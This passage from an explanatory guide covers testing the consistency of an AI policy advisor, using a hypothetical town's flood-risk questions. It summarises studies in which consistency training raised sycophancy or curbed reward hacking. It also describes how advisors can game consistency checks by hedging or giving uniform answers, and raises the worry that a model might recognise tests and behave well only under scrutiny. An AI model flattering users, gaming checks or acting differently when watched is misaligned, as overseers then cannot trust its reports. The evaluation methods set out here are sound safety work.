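| Picks the right moral of a fable, out of five | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and less sensitive to order, but its judgment didn't improve. Giving the untrained model four well-chosen examples produced an even wider gap between consistency and judgment. Its verdicts changed with the order only 2.1% of the time, but it accepted the user's framing in 29% of cases.

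The training rewarded good arguments, and the gain in consistency was a by-product, so this isn't quite a test of what Pres and colleagues propose. The second row is also a failure of consistency, because a model that sides with whichever party tells the story gives two incompatible verdicts on one dispute. A check that swapped narrators would have caught it. The fables are better evidence that consistency and accuracy can move in opposite directions, but this was one small model, and the drop was only 3 points.

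*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports a more direct test. The researchers deliberately trained faults into open models, applied seven methods of consistency training, and measured whether the faults grew or shrank. Consistency training usually reduced *reward hacking*, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, but it usually increased sycophancy. Only 25% of 174 training runs made the sycophantic models less likely to confirm a user's wrong answer to a simple arithmetic problem.

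Africa and Mani favour the explanation that sycophancy was the more stable fault. The sycophantic replies followed a rigid pattern of validation and praise, while the reward hacking took many forms. One of their methods trains a model to give the same answer to a leading question as to a neutral one, which helps only if the neutral answer is sound. If an advisor underestimates the river when asked neutrally, this method would teach it to do the same when asked a leading question.

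The risk may be smaller for commercial advisors. In the Llama models, consistency training raised sycophancy by about 20 percentage points in the base versions but had almost no net effect in the versions already trained to follow instructions. Africa and Mani still recommend testing for faults both before and after consistency training.

### Longer reasoning and neutral answers

If training is risky, an advisor might instead become more consistent by thinking for longer. Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025), in *Think Again!*, tested this on opinions. Ten models, all now old, answered questions on 20 topics such as immigration and free speech, first directly, then after writing out their reasoning, and then after reviewing that reasoning.

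Agreement across five repeats was lower for the reviewed answers than for the direct ones in nine of the ten models, and unchanged in the other. Consistency between different questions on one topic improved for nine of the ten, but only by about 0.04 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reasoning may lead a model to notice considerations on both sides and settle on a different one each time. Althoubi's models worked on problems with definite answers, and their errors became more uniform instead. Because a policy question usually mixes facts with opinions, an evaluator can't assume that extra reasoning will make policy advice steadier.

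The study also shows how neutral answers can raise a consistency score. Kour and colleagues rated each answer from −1 (strongly for one side) to 1 (strongly for the other) and scored consistency as one minus the standard deviation of the ratings within a topic. An advisor that strongly favors one side on nine questions and strongly favors the other on the tenth scores 0.4. An advisor that is neutral on nine and takes a strong position on the tenth scores 0.7, and one that is neutral on all ten gets a perfect 1. Across the models, strength of opinion and consistency had a correlation of about −0.9. Much of that correlation could come from the formula, so it doesn't show that models with strong opinions contradict themselves more.

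### Repairing a contradiction

When the town finds an unexplained contradiction, the evaluator can ask the advisor about it in a fresh session. The evaluator shows the advisor both questions and both answers, points out that they imply baselines of 2 and 0.4, and asks which answers, if any, it would change and what fact about the river decides the matter. The request shouldn't hint at which answer is wrong. It should also allow the advisor to keep both answers and explain why they are compatible, in case the evaluator has missed a good reason for the difference.

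One session isn't enough, because the advisor may favour whichever answer came last. The evaluator could run 20 sessions, with the levee first in half of them, and record the revised baselines and the reasons.

| What the advisor does in 20 sessions | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Raises the sirens' baseline to about 2 in 18 of them, and says each time that the chance of overtopping was too low | It has a stable view that the answer about sirens didn't reflect |
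| Changes whichever answer came second | It is reacting to the order |
| Moves both baselines to about 1.2 every time | It is splitting the difference, which reduces the expected error but adds no knowledge |
| Gives a new baseline each time | It has no settled estimate of the risk |

The evaluator should also show the advisor a few pairs of answers that already agree, with the same suggestion that something may be wrong. If the advisor readily rewrites these too, its willingness to revise the flood estimates means little. Asking a model to improve its own work can itself bias the result. When Africa and Mani had their sycophantic models review and improve their own drafts, then trained them on the results, sycophancy rose by almost 8 percentage points on average.

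Even the stable pattern in the table's top row doesn't show that 2 is correct, only that the advisor prefers it to its other answer. The advisor's reason is more useful than the number because the town may be able to check it. If the advisor says the river overtops the levee about once in fifty years, an engineer can compare that with the gauge records. The town has some reason to trust the revised answer if the advisor revised towards the records, but should discard both answers if it revised away from them.

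The repair also has to last beyond the session, which the advisor won't remember, or the next official to ask about sirens may get the old answer. The town could put what it has learned into a standing instruction, such as "Estimate the number of deaths without the measure first, and then apply the percentage reduction." Writing "Assume two flood deaths in ten years" would be simpler, but then the baselines would agree because the town had supplied them.

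To test whether the instruction works, the evaluator should write it using half of the forty pairs and try it on the other half, and preferably also on a different risk, such as heatwaves, because a repair can easily fail to carry over to new cases. When Paleka and colleagues corrected a forecaster's answers on negation, the forecaster became less consistent on several other checks. Twenty pairs is also a small sample. Suppose violations fall from 6 to 1 and no pair that passed before now fails. Even if the instruction had no effect, all five changes would go in the same direction one time in 16.

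The evaluator should test accuracy at the same time, using policies with known results. Flood warnings in other towns would work, as would some of the cases in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*. If the contradictions disappear but the advisor gets more of these cases wrong, the town should drop the instruction.

### Gaining consistency without better judgment

For an advisor under pressure to be consistent, hedging is easier than understanding floods. The evaluator can detect hedging by counting the answers that commit to a number or a verdict, before and after any repair. If contradictions fall from 8 to 2 while the advisor stops committing itself on 15 of the 40 pairs, the improvement probably comes from hedging. It is fairer to compare only the pairs on which the advisor committed itself both before and after the repair.

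The advisor can also give uniform answers. The standing instruction could cause this by accident if the advisor learns to start from the same number each time. To check for this, the evaluator could use the control pair with twice as many residents and also ask about a town on a hill, where the baseline should be close to zero.

It is harder to rule out that a model recognises the test. The town's questions all begin with the same two sentences about 1,000 residents and a levee. If a supplier trained its model on similar questions, the model might learn to match its baselines whenever a question began that way but still contradict itself in ordinary conversations. Pres and colleagues raise the more worrying possibility that strong pressure to be consistent everywhere could lead a model to form a stable picture of itself, including when people are evaluating it, and that it might then behave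 well only under scrutiny. They also argue that a model trained to describe its own behaviour accurately would be easier to audit. Neither possibility has much experimental support yet.

The town can test for the simpler version by hiding some pairs in realistic requests. The public works office might paste a page of budget notes and ask what a higher levee would achieve, and a week later the emergency office might forward a sales brochure for sirens. Both requests would still have to meet the usual conditions for a valid pair. If the advisor contradicts itself on 5% of the formal pairs and 25% of the disguised ones, the town should plan for the 25% rate.
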